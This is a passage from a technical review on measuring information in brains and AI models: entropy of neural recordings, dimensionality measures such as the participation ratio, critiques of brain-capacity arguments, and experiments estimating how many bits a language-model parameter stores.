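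It would also make the total entropy peak at 100 neurons and then fall. *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems* (Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham, 2008) points out that this is impossible, because adding a neuron to a recording cannot reduce the entropy of the neurons already in it.

Roudi and colleagues also showed that a pairwise model will fit a small enough group of neurons well, whatever the larger network is like. A good fit is evidence about larger groups only if the group tested is well above a critical size, which is 1 divided by the average probability that a neuron fires in a time bin. For neurons that fire once a second and bins of 20 milliseconds, the critical size is about 50, so good fits to groups of ten did not show that the model would fit a whole retina. Shorter bins raise the critical size and make the model appear to fit better, but they also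 make neighbouring bins correlated, which the model ignores.

How densely researchers sample the neurons matters too. Meshulam and Bialek describe models of 100 neurons in the mouse hippocampus. The model accurately predicted how often various numbers of neurons would fire together when they came from a circle 0.07 millimetres in radius, but its predictions failed when the radius was 0.22 millimetres, even though the correlations between pairs had nearly the same distribution. A hundred neurons scattered across a whole brain would be a far sparser sample.

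### What counts as a state

The entropy of a snapshot also depends on how long the snapshot lasts. *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (2026) analyses 146 recordings with time bins ranging from 10 milliseconds to about two-thirds of a second. The effect is easy to calculate for a single neuron that fires at random, once a second on average, if we record only whether it fires during each bin.

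| Bin width | Entropy per snapshot | Entropy per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 0.02 bits | 10.4 bits |
| 20 ms | 0.14 bits | 7.0 bits |
| 667 ms | 1.0 bit | 1.5 bits |

The longest bin gives 50 times as much entropy per snapshot as the shortest, but only a seventh as much per second. A figure for the entropy of brain activity therefore means little without the bin width used to calculate it.

Researchers also have to choose which variables to include. Neurons in the worm *C. elegans* do not fire discrete pulses, so one group sorted their activity into three levels instead of two. For n neurons, this raises the number of possible configurations from 2ⁿ to 3ⁿ, even though the worm is unchanged. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2019), in *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons*, instead reduced the number of variables by repeatedly merging correlated neurons.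 They treat the choice of which details to ignore as arbitrary and study what happens as it changes.

Not every difference between patterns matters to the animal. When Tkačik and colleagues replayed a film, groups of 100 neurons almost never repeated a response exactly, but their activity reliably returned to the same cluster of similar patterns at the same point in the film. Counting every pattern separately therefore includes a lot of noise.

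### The argument that the brain cannot be a digital computer

Knight argues that a person's conscious experience over a lifetime requires 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits, while the brain can store only 2.8 × 10¹⁵. Knight calculates the brain's capacity by assuming 86 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse. The estimate for lifetime experience starts with the number of bits needed to specify everything a person could distinguish in a single moment.

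| Sense | Bits per moment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | 150,000 | 15,000 patches of skin at 10 bits each |
| Sight | 25,000 | Compressed video, reduced about tenfold |
| Hearing | 320 | Compressed audio, reduced tenfold |
| Smell | 40 | About a trillion distinguishable odours |
| Taste | 40 | Set equal to smell |

These add up to 175,400 bits, which Knight rounds up to 200,000. Knight then calculates the lifetime total by assuming 15 moments a second for 100 years, including sleep.

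Touch makes up 86% of the sum and is its weakest estimate. Knight allows for redundancy in sight and hearing but not in touch. Ten bits per patch would require 1,024 equally likely sensations, independent of those in neighbouring patches. This is like assuming that 120 retinal neurons must carry 120 bits. Reducing the touch estimate tenfold, as Knight does for sight and hearing, lowers the lifetime total to 1.9 × 10¹⁵ bits, which would fit in the brain as Knight describes it.

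The capacity estimate may also be too high. Knight assumes 7,000 synapses for every neuron, a figure taken from one type of neuron in the cortex, although most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. With AI Impacts' upper estimate of 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the capacity drops to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bits, which is too small to hold the experience. A 3.4-fold gap is too small to support a conclusion when both estimates are this uncertain.

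The argument depends even more on the premise that the brain must hold the whole history at once. Knight gives the example of tasting red wine, which is unremarkable if the previous sip was also red but surprising if it was white. Because the experience depends on both sips, Knight concludes that specifying it takes two moments' worth of bits. Knight extends this reasoning to a lifetime to get the full total, and says it applies even to moments the person has forgotten.

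Many different histories of experience can lead to the same brain state, just as many different series of transactions can lead to the same bank balance, so the state can take far fewer bits to store than the history. For example, to be surprised that a sip of wine is red, a person needs to retain only that the last sip was white, not the sunset they saw while drinking it.

Knight's total would be right only if every distinguishable history left a person in a different state. Every moment would have to leave a permanent trace, at a rate of 3 million bits per second. In Landauer's memory tests, people retained about 2 bits per second. Forgotten experiences may still leave traces, but Knight gives no evidence that all of them remain.

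Even if the premise were true, it would be a problem for any device with too few distinguishable states, whether analogue or digital. Knight suggests that consciousness may not come entirely from the brain, that the brain may use non-classical computation, or that estimates of its capacity may be wrong. A simpler explanation is that the brain discards most of its input.

### Limits on inputs and outputs

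A system with N distinguishable states can tell apart at most N inputs at any one time and choose among at most N responses. Its entropy similarly limits how much information it can carry, so one snapshot of Tkačik and colleagues' 120 neurons can carry at most about 20 bits about the film.

In *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, Nikolić (2015) uses such a limit to rank kinds of AI. The argument relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many states as the system it controls. Nikolić calculates that the brain's synapses hold 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits and equates this with 2.4 × 10¹⁵ states. English allows about 2 × 10¹⁸ five-word sentences of one simple form, so Nikolić concludes that a brain with a single level of learning could not tell most of them apart. On this argument, human-level AI would need an additional level that rapidly reorganizes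 the network.

The calculation adds the numbers of states of the synapses when it should multiply them. If each synapse has 24 states, 10¹⁴ synapses have 24 to the power 10¹⁴ configurations, not 24 × 10¹⁴. Distinguishing 2 × 10¹⁸ sentences takes only 61 bits, which 14 synapses could hold.

A system that knows 15,000 words and some rules for combining them can handle sentences it has never stored. Nikolić's argument would make more sense if the brain instead had to store a separate template for every sentence, because 2 × 10¹⁸ templates would not fit in 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. How much a system with such rules can do depends on how it uses its states, which we can't work out from the number of states. For example, a language model has as many possible weight settings before training, when it produces gibberish, as it does afterwards.

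## Neural recordings: how many dimensions activity uses

Recordings of neurons can partly reveal how a brain uses its possible states. If the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, their joint activity stays on a line, although it could in principle cover a plane. Its effective dimensionality is therefore 1 rather than 2. Neuroscientists disagree about whether effective dimensionality has an upper limit, largely because they use different criteria for how much activity must vary along a direction for that direction to count.

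### Principal components and the participation ratio

The activity of 100 neurons at one moment can be plotted as a point in a space of 100 dimensions, with one axis for each neuron. A recording is a cloud of such points. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are called the principal components. The variance along each component is its eigenvalue, and the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is the variance spectrum.

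The participation ratio summarizes the spectrum in one number:

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

where λ₁ to λ_N are the eigenvalues. If ten components have equal variance and the others have none, D is 10. If one component has 90% of the variance and nine others share the rest equally, D is only 1.2. Squaring gives the large eigenvalues most of the weight, so thousands of weak components may hardly affect the result.

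Clouds with very different shapes can have the same ratio. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, give the example of three neurons whose eigenvalues are either 7, 7 and 1 or 9, 3 and 3. In both cases D is 225/99, or about 2.3, but the first cloud is shaped like a pancake and the second like a cigar.

The choice of measure matters most when the spectrum has a long tail. Suppose the variance of the nth component is proportional to 1/n, a pattern researchers have reported in mouse visual cortex. The table below gives four measures of this spectrum. Effective rank is 2 raised to the entropy, in bits, of the components' shares of the variance.

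| Measure | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 58 | 126 |
| Components needed for 50% of the variance | 75 | 749 |
| Effective rank | 740 | 10,900 |
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 3,760 | 237,000 |

With 100 times as many neurons, the participation ratio roughly doubles, while the number of components needed for 90% of the variance rises 63-fold. A researcher using the first measure could report that dimensionality hardly grows, while one using the second could report, from the same spectrum, that it grows almost as fast as the number of neurons. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' outputs are, likewise warns that effective rank and the participation ratio can disagree when the spectrum has a heavy tail.

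The D largest components typically explain 70% to 80% of the variance, according to a common rule of thumb cited in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025). The rule fails for the 1/n spectrum. With 10,000 components, D is 58 and the first 58 components explain 47% of the variance. With a million, D is 126 and the first 126 explain 38%.

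### When the participation ratio levels off

Researchers can also calculate D without finding principal components. They start from the covariance matrix, a table with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere. Covariance measures how much two neurons' activity rises and falls together.

The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the neurons, which is N times the average variance a. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. N of those entries are variances and N(N − 1) are covariances. Three ratios describe them:

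- v is the standard deviation of the variances, divided by a.
- m is the average covariance, divided by a.
- s is the standard deviation of the covariances, divided by a.

The average of a set of squares equals the squared average plus the squared standard deviation. The variances therefore contribute Na²(1 + v²) to the sum, and the covariances contribute N(N − 1)a²(m² + s²). Dividing (Na)² by the total gives the formula that Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, apply to recordings from mice:

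D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

For small N, D grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons. For large N, the covariances dominate and D approaches 1/(m² + s²). For example, if v is 1, m is 0 and s is 0.1, then D is 33 for 100 neurons, 83 for 1,000 and 98 for 10,000. These correlations are so weak that any two neurons look almost independent, but together they keep D below 100 no matter how many neurons there are.

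The ceiling exists only if m and s stay constant as N grows. With a 1/n spectrum, D more than doubles between 10,000 and a million neurons, so m² + s² must fall by about half. Random samples from one fixed population keep the same m and s on average, because the covariance of two neurons doesn't depend on how many others the experimenter records. But larger recordings often include neurons that are farther apart. If those neurons are less correlated, m² + s² falls and the ceiling rises.

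Dahmen and colleagues used electrodes to record 125 to 520 neurons per session, over 26 sessions, in the visual cortex of mice that saw only a grey screen. Activity switched abruptly between states, partly depending on whether the mouse was running. Each switch changed the firing of many neurons at once, so the team calculated D within each state as well as for whole sessions. When they used the formula to extrapolate to larger populations, D levelled off within a few thousand neurons.

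To check the extrapolation, they imaged about 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex of mice, took random samples of 275 and used them to predict D for the full set. On average, the true value was within one standard deviation of the prediction, and that standard deviation was typically 28% of the true value. This is good evidence for a ceiling within one patch of cortex, but little evidence about the cortex as a whole, because the samples and the full recording came from the same patch.

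Small recordings can't show whether D has a ceiling. When Dahmen and colleagues simulated two networks, one with strong connections between neurons and one with weak, D grew similarly in both in small samples and diverged only in larger ones. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) reports that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of rats grew linearly with the number of neurons. The formula predicts nearly linear growth in small samples whether or not D later levels off.

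### The 1/n spectrum in mouse visual cortex

The 1/n pattern comes from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) by Stringer and colleagues. They showed awake mice around 2,800 natural images, twice each, and imaged about 10,000 neurons at a time. Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same image, and this noise adds variance. To remove it, the team found the principal components and then counted only the variance that recurred on the second showing.

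Stringer and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect a 1/n spectrum. A spectrum that falls slowly uses many dimensions, so the neurons can carry more information. But if it falls more slowly than about 1/n, a tiny change in an image can produce a completely different response. A 1/n spectrum would therefore use as many dimensions as possible while still giving similar responses to similar images.

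Pospisil and Pillow (2024) reanalyzed the same recordings in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* and argue that the original method is biased. Noise tilts the estimated components away from the true ones, so the method measures variance along slightly wrong directions. They instead estimated the averages of the eigenvalues, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, which doesn't require finding any directions, and then fitted a spectrum to those averages. In the best fit, the variance of the nth component fell as 1/n^0.5 over roughly the first ten components and as 1/n^1.2 after that.

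Compared with a 1/n spectrum, the new spectrum has higher dimensionality by one measure and lower by another. Its participation ratio was 1.68 times higher on average, but it took only 357 components to reach 75% of the variance, instead of 902. The first ten components explain about 30% of the variance in both spectra, but they are more nearly equal in the new one, which raises the participation ratio. The new spectrum then falls faster, so it needs fewer components to reach 75%.

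The preprint therefore describes the visual cortex as much higher-dimensional, as measured by the participation ratio, than researchers had thought. The abstract of the journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes "a substantially lower-dimensional representation", though both descriptions are consistent with the same reanalysis.

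There is some evidence of a similar spectrum in monkeys. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in the primary visual cortex of macaques. That result comes from only 166 neurons and depends on the method that Pospisil and Pillow criticize, and the study calls for larger recordings.

### Dimensions that keep appearing

Recordings of far more neurons suggest that dimensionality may have no ceiling. In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) imaged a million neurons across the cortex of mice that were free to run on a treadmill or groom. Dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to behaviour, and much of the rest was spread over thousands more.

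Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* explains that the team counted dimensions whose signals they could tell apart from noise. More than 90% of these had no link to the animals' movements or what they sensed. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, doesn't know what these dimensions are for, but suggests they may reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation. The count shows that the signals are real, but not that the rest of the brain uses them.

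A count of this kind can grow without limit while the participation ratio, D, stays small. If 16 dimensions contain half of the variance, D is highest when those 16 share their half equally and the other half is spread over infinitely many tiny dimensions. Each of the 16 then has 1/32 of the variance, and D is 1 / (16 × (1/32)²) = 64. The activity that Manley and colleagues describe therefore has a participation ratio of at most 64, however many neurons they record, which is compatible with the ceiling that Dahmen and colleagues found.

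Wang and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in one animal, the larval zebrafish. They imaged nearly the whole brain while the fish hunted or behaved spontaneously. They recorded about 2,000 regions of interest in each fish, each about 17 micrometres across and probably containing several neurons. As they included more regions, the participation ratio rose towards the finite limit that the formula above predicts.

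However, the spectrum had nearly the same shape at every sample size when each component's rank was divided by the number of regions. A component one-tenth of the way down the list had about the same variance in a sample of 500 regions as in one of 2,000. In the same fish, the number of components above any given variance must therefore keep growing in proportion to the sample, at least over the range where the spectra match.

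Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, go further and call the dimensionality of human visual cortex "ill-defined". They used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of tissue. Each participant saw about 10,000 natural scenes, each more than once. They counted only variance that recurred when images were repeated and that appeared with images held back from the first step of the analysis. The spectrum of this variance followed a power law across almost four orders of magnitude of components, with no sign of an end. They infer that previous estimates of dimensionality mostly reflect how many images and recording channels an experiment had.

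That criticism applies to counts of detectable components, but less to the participation ratio. For one participant, the variance of the nth component fell as 1/n^1.6. If that held exactly, the participation ratio would be about 4.5 even with infinitely many components, and the first ten would contain 82% of the variance. Gauthaman and colleagues caution that the exponent depends on the estimation method, so 4.5 is only an illustration. The weak components could also matter even if the ratio is low. Many of them matched between participants once the team had aligned their brain responses, which would be unlikely if they were noise.

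| Study | Recording | Activity | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer and colleagues | About 10,000 neurons, mouse visual cortex | Natural images | Variance falls as 1/n |
| Pospisil and Pillow | Same data | Natural images | Variance falls slowly, then faster than 1/n |
| Manley and colleagues | A million neurons, whole mouse cortex | Spontaneous behaviour | Number of reliable dimensions keeps growing |
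| Wang and colleagues | About 2,000 regions, zebrafish brain | Hunting and spontaneous behaviour | Participation ratio levels off |
| Gauthaman and colleagues | Functional MRI, human visual cortex | Natural scenes | Power law with no visible end |
| Dahmen and colleagues | 125 to 520 neurons, mouse visual cortex | Grey screen | Participation ratio levels off within a few thousand neurons |

Much of the conflict in the table comes from the choice of measure. Removing noise has a smaller but still large effect. In a reanalysis of the same mouse recordings, it cut the number of components needed for 75% of the variance by a factor of 2.5. Mazzucato and colleagues also found that, as more neurons were included, dimensionality grew significantly faster between stimuli than during them, so studies of spontaneous activity and of responses to images may differ for that reason alone. Nobody has measured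 how much this contributes to the differences in the table.

Recordings of a few hundred neurons are enough to find the strongest dimensions, and *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* found that tens of neurons were enough to identify the main patterns of shared activity in primate visual cortex. Researchers disagree about how to extrapolate from such recordings to an entire cortex. Whether its participation ratio levels off as early as that of a single patch depends on how weakly distant neurons are correlated.

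### Whether information levels off

A limit on how many dimensions neural activity uses need not limit the information it carries, because a weak signal can still be easy to read if there is very little noise in the same direction. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, asked how well an ideal observer could detect a small change in the tilt of a striped pattern from the responses of neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex. They studied recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, which passively watched patterns tilted between 43° and 47°, about 1,000 times per degree.

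They used linear Fisher information. To calculate it, they split the noise into its principal components, divided the squared strength of the signal along each one by the variance of the noise there, and added up the results. The squared strength of the whole signal grows in proportion to the number of neurons recorded. The variance of the strongest noise components grows just as fast, so extra neurons don't help along those directions. If the whole signal lay there, information would level off, as earlier studies of large recordings had reported.

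Moosavi and colleagues found that enough of the signal lay along less noisy components for information to keep growing with the number of neurons, N. In one mouse, it grew as N^0.52. After they corrected for the limited number of trials, the average exponents for the five mice imply growth closer to N^0.7. They attribute the earlier conclusion to oversimplified assumptions about how noise changes with population size.

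This growth is slow, but the formula sets no limit on it. Fisher information rises with the square of precision, and each doubling of precision adds one bit. If Fisher information grows as N^0.52, having 1,000 times as many neurons would make the observer's estimate of the tilt about six times as precise, adding only 2.6 bits. Growth as N^0.7 would add 3.5 bits. The theory also leaves out the limit set by the retina, since the brain can't know more about the tilt than the retina provides.

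### How sample size and noise change the answer

A recording includes only some of a brain's neurons and the experimenter can show only some of the possible images. Chun and colleagues worked out how this affects the participation ratio. If P is the number of stimuli, Q the number of neurons and D the true ratio, the measured value is approximately

1 / (1/P + 1/Q + 1/D)

This holds when the number of stimuli, the number of neurons and the true ratio are all large, the data are centred on zero, and no stimulus or neuron produces much stronger responses than the others. With 200 stimuli, 100 neurons and a true ratio of 50, the measured ratio is about 29. The smallest of the three numbers has the most influence, so the ratio measured in a small experiment mostly reflects how many stimuli or neurons were used.

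The error arises because the usual calculation multiplies some responses by themselves. Chun and colleagues leave out these products and average only over combinations of different stimuli and different neurons. To remove noise, they multiply responses from one showing of the stimuli by responses from a second. Noise that is independent between showings then averages out, so two showings are enough. In simulations, the corrected estimate was close to the known true value across a wide range of sample sizes. It also stayed nearly constant when they used smaller and smaller parts of recordings from mice, macaques and people.

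### Measuring the dimensionality of artificial networks

An experimenter can record every unit in an artificial network without noise. Chun and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3. They gave it 483 sentences in each of nine languages and recorded the activations of 4,096 units at the last token of each sentence, so each sentence was a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The participation ratio rose towards the middle layers and then fell. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, but it still rose and fell at roughly the right layers.

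The results also vary between language models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance in several of them. BERT, Gemma and Llama compressed their representations in similar ways from layer to layer, while GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia showed the opposite trend in their middle layers.

Even without noise in the units, the estimates can be biased. Some researchers represent a word by averaging its activations over many contexts. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows that variation between contexts leaves an error in each average. This error is spread over all directions, so it makes the participation ratio too high. In better models, a word's representation depends more on its context, so the error is largest in the models that researchers most want to compare. A second bias makes the ratio too low, because a limited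 sample exaggerates the differences between eigenvalues. The paper removes both biases by splitting the contexts into two halves and using only the variation that appears in both.

Many studies of language models instead measure intrinsic dimensionality, which describes a small neighbourhood of the cloud. A coiled wire has an intrinsic dimensionality of 1, because anything moving along it can only go forwards or backwards, but the coil takes up three dimensions of space. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, so comparing one model's intrinsic dimensionality with another model's participation ratio would be meaningless.

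### Whether more dimensions are better

There are plausible arguments for both low and high dimensionality. A network whose activity uses few dimensions can ignore irrelevant details and resist noise, while one that uses many can support more kinds of distinctions, including ones it has not yet had to make.

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) tested this on 568 layers of image-recognition networks. They measured each layer's participation ratio on 10,000 photographs, then used its activations to predict the responses of 168 recording sites in monkey inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. Layers with more dimensions predicted the responses better. This also held when they compared the same layer across networks with different training, so neither depth nor the number of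 units could explain it. They found a similar relationship with human brain scans, but none in monkey primary visual cortex.

Networks with more dimensions were also better at learning new categories. Elmoznino and Bonner kept each network fixed, averaged its activations for 50 example images of each of 50 unfamiliar categories, and assigned each new image to the category with the nearest average. In a space with more dimensions, a category's images lie closer to their average along the line joining it to another category's average, so fewer of them fall nearer the other average.

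Across a more varied set of trained networks, Conwell and colleagues found no relationship between dimensionality and how well a network predicts brain activity. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that the networks compared differed in design, which can change the spectrum for reasons unrelated to learning. For example, a network can multiply its activations along one direction by 10 and undo this in the next layer without changing its output. If two directions start with equal variance, scaling one of them this way reduces their participation ratio from 2 to 1.02. Elmoznino and Bonner also point out that Conwell and colleagues included variation across positions in the image, which they themselves had averaged out.

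This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim. If dimensionality predicts brain responses only among networks of similar design, it can't serve as a general measure for ranking a convolutional network, a language model and a brain.

Other work on vision gives further reasons for doubt. *TopoNets* (2025), which describes networks that place similar units near each other as the cortex does, cites evidence that models with fewer dimensions predict high-level visual cortex better. Its own networks recognized images more accurately than an earlier type of brain-like network with the same dimensionality. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar and Feather, 2023) found that networks with several different kinds of spectrum predicted brain responses equally well. In its analysis, prediction depends on both how variance is spread over a model's components and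 how well those components line up with the brain's responses.

Evidence from language models is similarly mixed. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used models' representations of image captions to predict activity in the human visual cortex. The best predictions came from layers after the peak in intrinsic dimensionality. The peak may mark where a model starts to represent abstract meaning, in which case the number of dimensions would be a sign of useful processing but not its cause. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also attributes the match between models and brain activity to abstraction, and notes that others consider the match a side effect of how general the representations are.

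*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) reports that a small number of directions in a model's representation account for its linear match with brain activity in people listening to natural speech. It criticizes measures of the whole representation, including intrinsic dimensionality, because they don't identify which directions predict the brain's responses. Two models could therefore share those directions with the brain but differ greatly in how many others they have.

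*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters and measured the effective rank of the weights that turn a model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. Effective rank was "predictive but not deterministic" of performance on language tasks. It is a property of weights rather than activity, so it has no counterpart in brain recordings.

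### What a fair comparison requires

Published estimates of dimensionality for a brain and a model can differ even when the true values are equal. Suppose both have a true participation ratio of 1,000. An experimenter records 300 neurons in the brain while showing it 500 images, and records all 4,096 units in a layer of the model while giving it 10,000 inputs. By Chun and colleagues' approximation, the brain's measured ratio is 158 and the model's is 744. The model appears to have almost five times as many dimensions only because the experimenter recorded more units and used more inputs.

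The experimenter can avoid this by using the same number of units and inputs, or the same corrected estimator, for both. Separating a brain's responses from noise takes at least two showings of every stimulus, whereas a model that gives the same activations every time needs only one. Noise left in the brain data adds dimensions that carry no information about the stimulus.

A fair comparison also requires giving the brain and the model the same inputs. A narrow set of images produces activity with few dimensions in any network, and spontaneous brain activity has no obvious equivalent in a language model, which computes nothing until it receives a token. Chun and colleagues come closest to a common standard because they used the same corrected estimator on data from mice, macaques, people and Llama 3. But the animals and people saw photographs while the model processed sentences, so their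 estimates don't show whether a brain or a language model uses more dimensions.

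## Training experiments: how many bits a model parameter holds

An experimenter who trains a language model has a record of everything it has seen, and can keep adding data of known information content until the model stores no more. Psychologists have no such record for a person, so they can only sample the person's memory. Under favourable conditions, language models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The rate depends on the data, the length of training and the numerical precision, and researchers have measured it directly only in models much smaller than commercial ones.

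### Filling a model with random tokens

A model can produce the right text without having memorized it, for example by working out the answer to a sum. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random tokens. They drew each token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. The data have no general pattern to learn, so a model that predicts a training sequence better than chance must have stored something about that sequence.

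The team measured storage by compression. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a technique called arithmetic coding can use those probabilities to write a token of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. A model that has stored nothing about a sequence gives each token a probability of 1/2,048, so the code takes all 704 bits. If training has raised the probability of every correct token to ½, the code takes 64 bits, and the model has stored the other 640. For n sequences,

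bits memorized = 704n − total length of the code

The team trained fresh copies of each model on larger and larger datasets. The models memorized small datasets completely. Once a dataset contained more bits than the model could hold, the number of bits memorized stopped growing. The team took the highest number memorized as the model's capacity.

The largest model in the results table has 6.86 million parameters and stored 2.51 × 10⁷ bits (about 3.1 megabytes), or 3.65 bits per parameter. The total equals the content of about 35,700 random sequences. A figure caption gives it as "23.9 MB", but that number is in megabits. At 16 bits each, the model's weights take up 13.7 megabytes, so the data filled 23% of the available space.

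Across 16 combinations of depth and width, capacity ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. The average was 3.51, and the headline estimate is about 3.6. The two lowest figures came from extreme shapes, one with eight very narrow layers and one with a single wide layer. At 32-bit precision, the average rose only to 3.83, a gain equal to 2% of the 16 bits added to each parameter.

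These figures are lower bounds, since training may end too early or not find the best possible weights. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method on a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The figure was still rising at that point, but more slowly.

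The models' small size is a bigger limitation. The table covers models with 80,000 to 6.86 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 400,000 times as many as the largest of them. Morris and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but used those to test whether an outsider can tell if a passage was in the training data.

### What happens when the data no longer fit

A model may predict a passage of ordinary text well because it knows the language, not because it has memorized the passage. In their experiments on web text, Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a larger one trained on far more text. They counted as memorized only the bits by which the smaller model predicted its own training passages better than the larger model did.

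This kind of memorization rose at first as the dataset grew. Once the data exceeded the model's capacity, memorization fell and the model began to predict unseen text better. The team suggests that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns. Models trained on enough text could still complete some training passages word for word, but hardly more often than passages they had never seen.

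A full store and a capable model are therefore different things. A model filled with random tokens has used all its capacity and can do nothing useful, while a model trained on a vast amount of text may retain little about any particular passage. The second model's weights also hold information about language in general, but these experiments do not measure how many bits that takes. The version of the paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 has a more fitting title, *How much can language models memorize?*

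Models can generalize for reasons other than running out of room to memorize. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models to divide in clock-style arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a chosen prime, using half of the possible problems for each model. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorize all the training answers, yet learned the general rule without memorizing first.

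Song and Ye explain this by speed. A model memorizes first only if memorizing is faster than finding the rule, and memorizing is faster when the data take up a smaller share of the model's capacity. On their fitted curve, memorizing random answers that fill a tenth of a model's capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, while filling half of it takes about 3,100. Large models can therefore memorize the answers long before they find the rule, while small ones often find the rule first. So a model can generalize well without having filled its capacity.

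### Facts about people who do not exist

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and gender. Picking these attributes from the lists they used takes 47.6 bits per person, and picking a million names out of 160 million possible ones adds 7.3 bits per name. A million biographies contain about 55 million bits in total. To find how many of those bits a model had learned, they used the probabilities it gave to the names and facts and ignored the surrounding wording.

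The trained models ranged from 1 million to 500 million parameters. Whatever their depth or width, the best models at each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing a million biographies takes a model with about 27 million parameters.

Models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different words each time, to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. With the same 100 exposures, they stored only a twentieth as many useful facts when seven-eighths of the training text consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely to learn. When a special marker was placed in front of the useful biographies, models stored half as many useful facts as they did without the extra text. Commercial models train on web text full of details that appear once or twice,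 so they may hold far fewer than 2 bits of useful facts per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the models could answer questions about what they had stored. They trained each model to answer questions about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. The models could answer most questions about facts they had memorized, although the number of correct answers was lower by a factor of about 1.2 for models right at their capacity. This worked only because each biography had appeared in many wordings. When each person had one fixed biography, models stored nearly 2 bits per parameter and could complete the original sentences, but they could answer almost no questions. A storage estimate for a model, like one for a person, therefore depends on how recall is tested.

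At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate contain 20.5 billion words in total. For that to be true, each word would have to add less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average, but they did not measure how much each word adds.

### Why 2 and 3.6 bits do not conflict

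The random-token experiment counts every bit the model stores, while the biography experiment counts only the names and facts. A model trained on the biographies also has to store English sentence patterns, the lists of universities and employers, and the connection between different wordings of the same fact, none of which is counted.

The two experiments also differ in training length. In a dataset just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model, each random sequence appeared about 57,000 times during training, while each biography appeared 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that more training would raise their figure, which suggests that the data matter more than the number of exposures, but neither experiment separates the two effects. The 2-bit figure also matches Gardner's limit for a single neuron with yes/no answers, which may be a coincidence.

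Other set-ups give different rates. Song and Ye obtained only 0.785 bits per parameter when their models had to memorize one random answer per problem. Tan and colleagues found large differences even between similar numbers of parameters. They studied adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the layers that process each token separately, but 2.03 in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A similar number of parameters trained as extra input before the text stored 0.19 bits each.

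The training method also affects how much of its capacity a model uses, so models with the same number of parameters and the same skill can memorize different amounts. Tan and colleagues taught the same adapter three-digit addition in two ways, by showing it correct answers and by rewarding its own correct attempts. At equal accuracy, the adapter that was shown answers stored about three times as much information about particular training examples.

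### Storage at low precision

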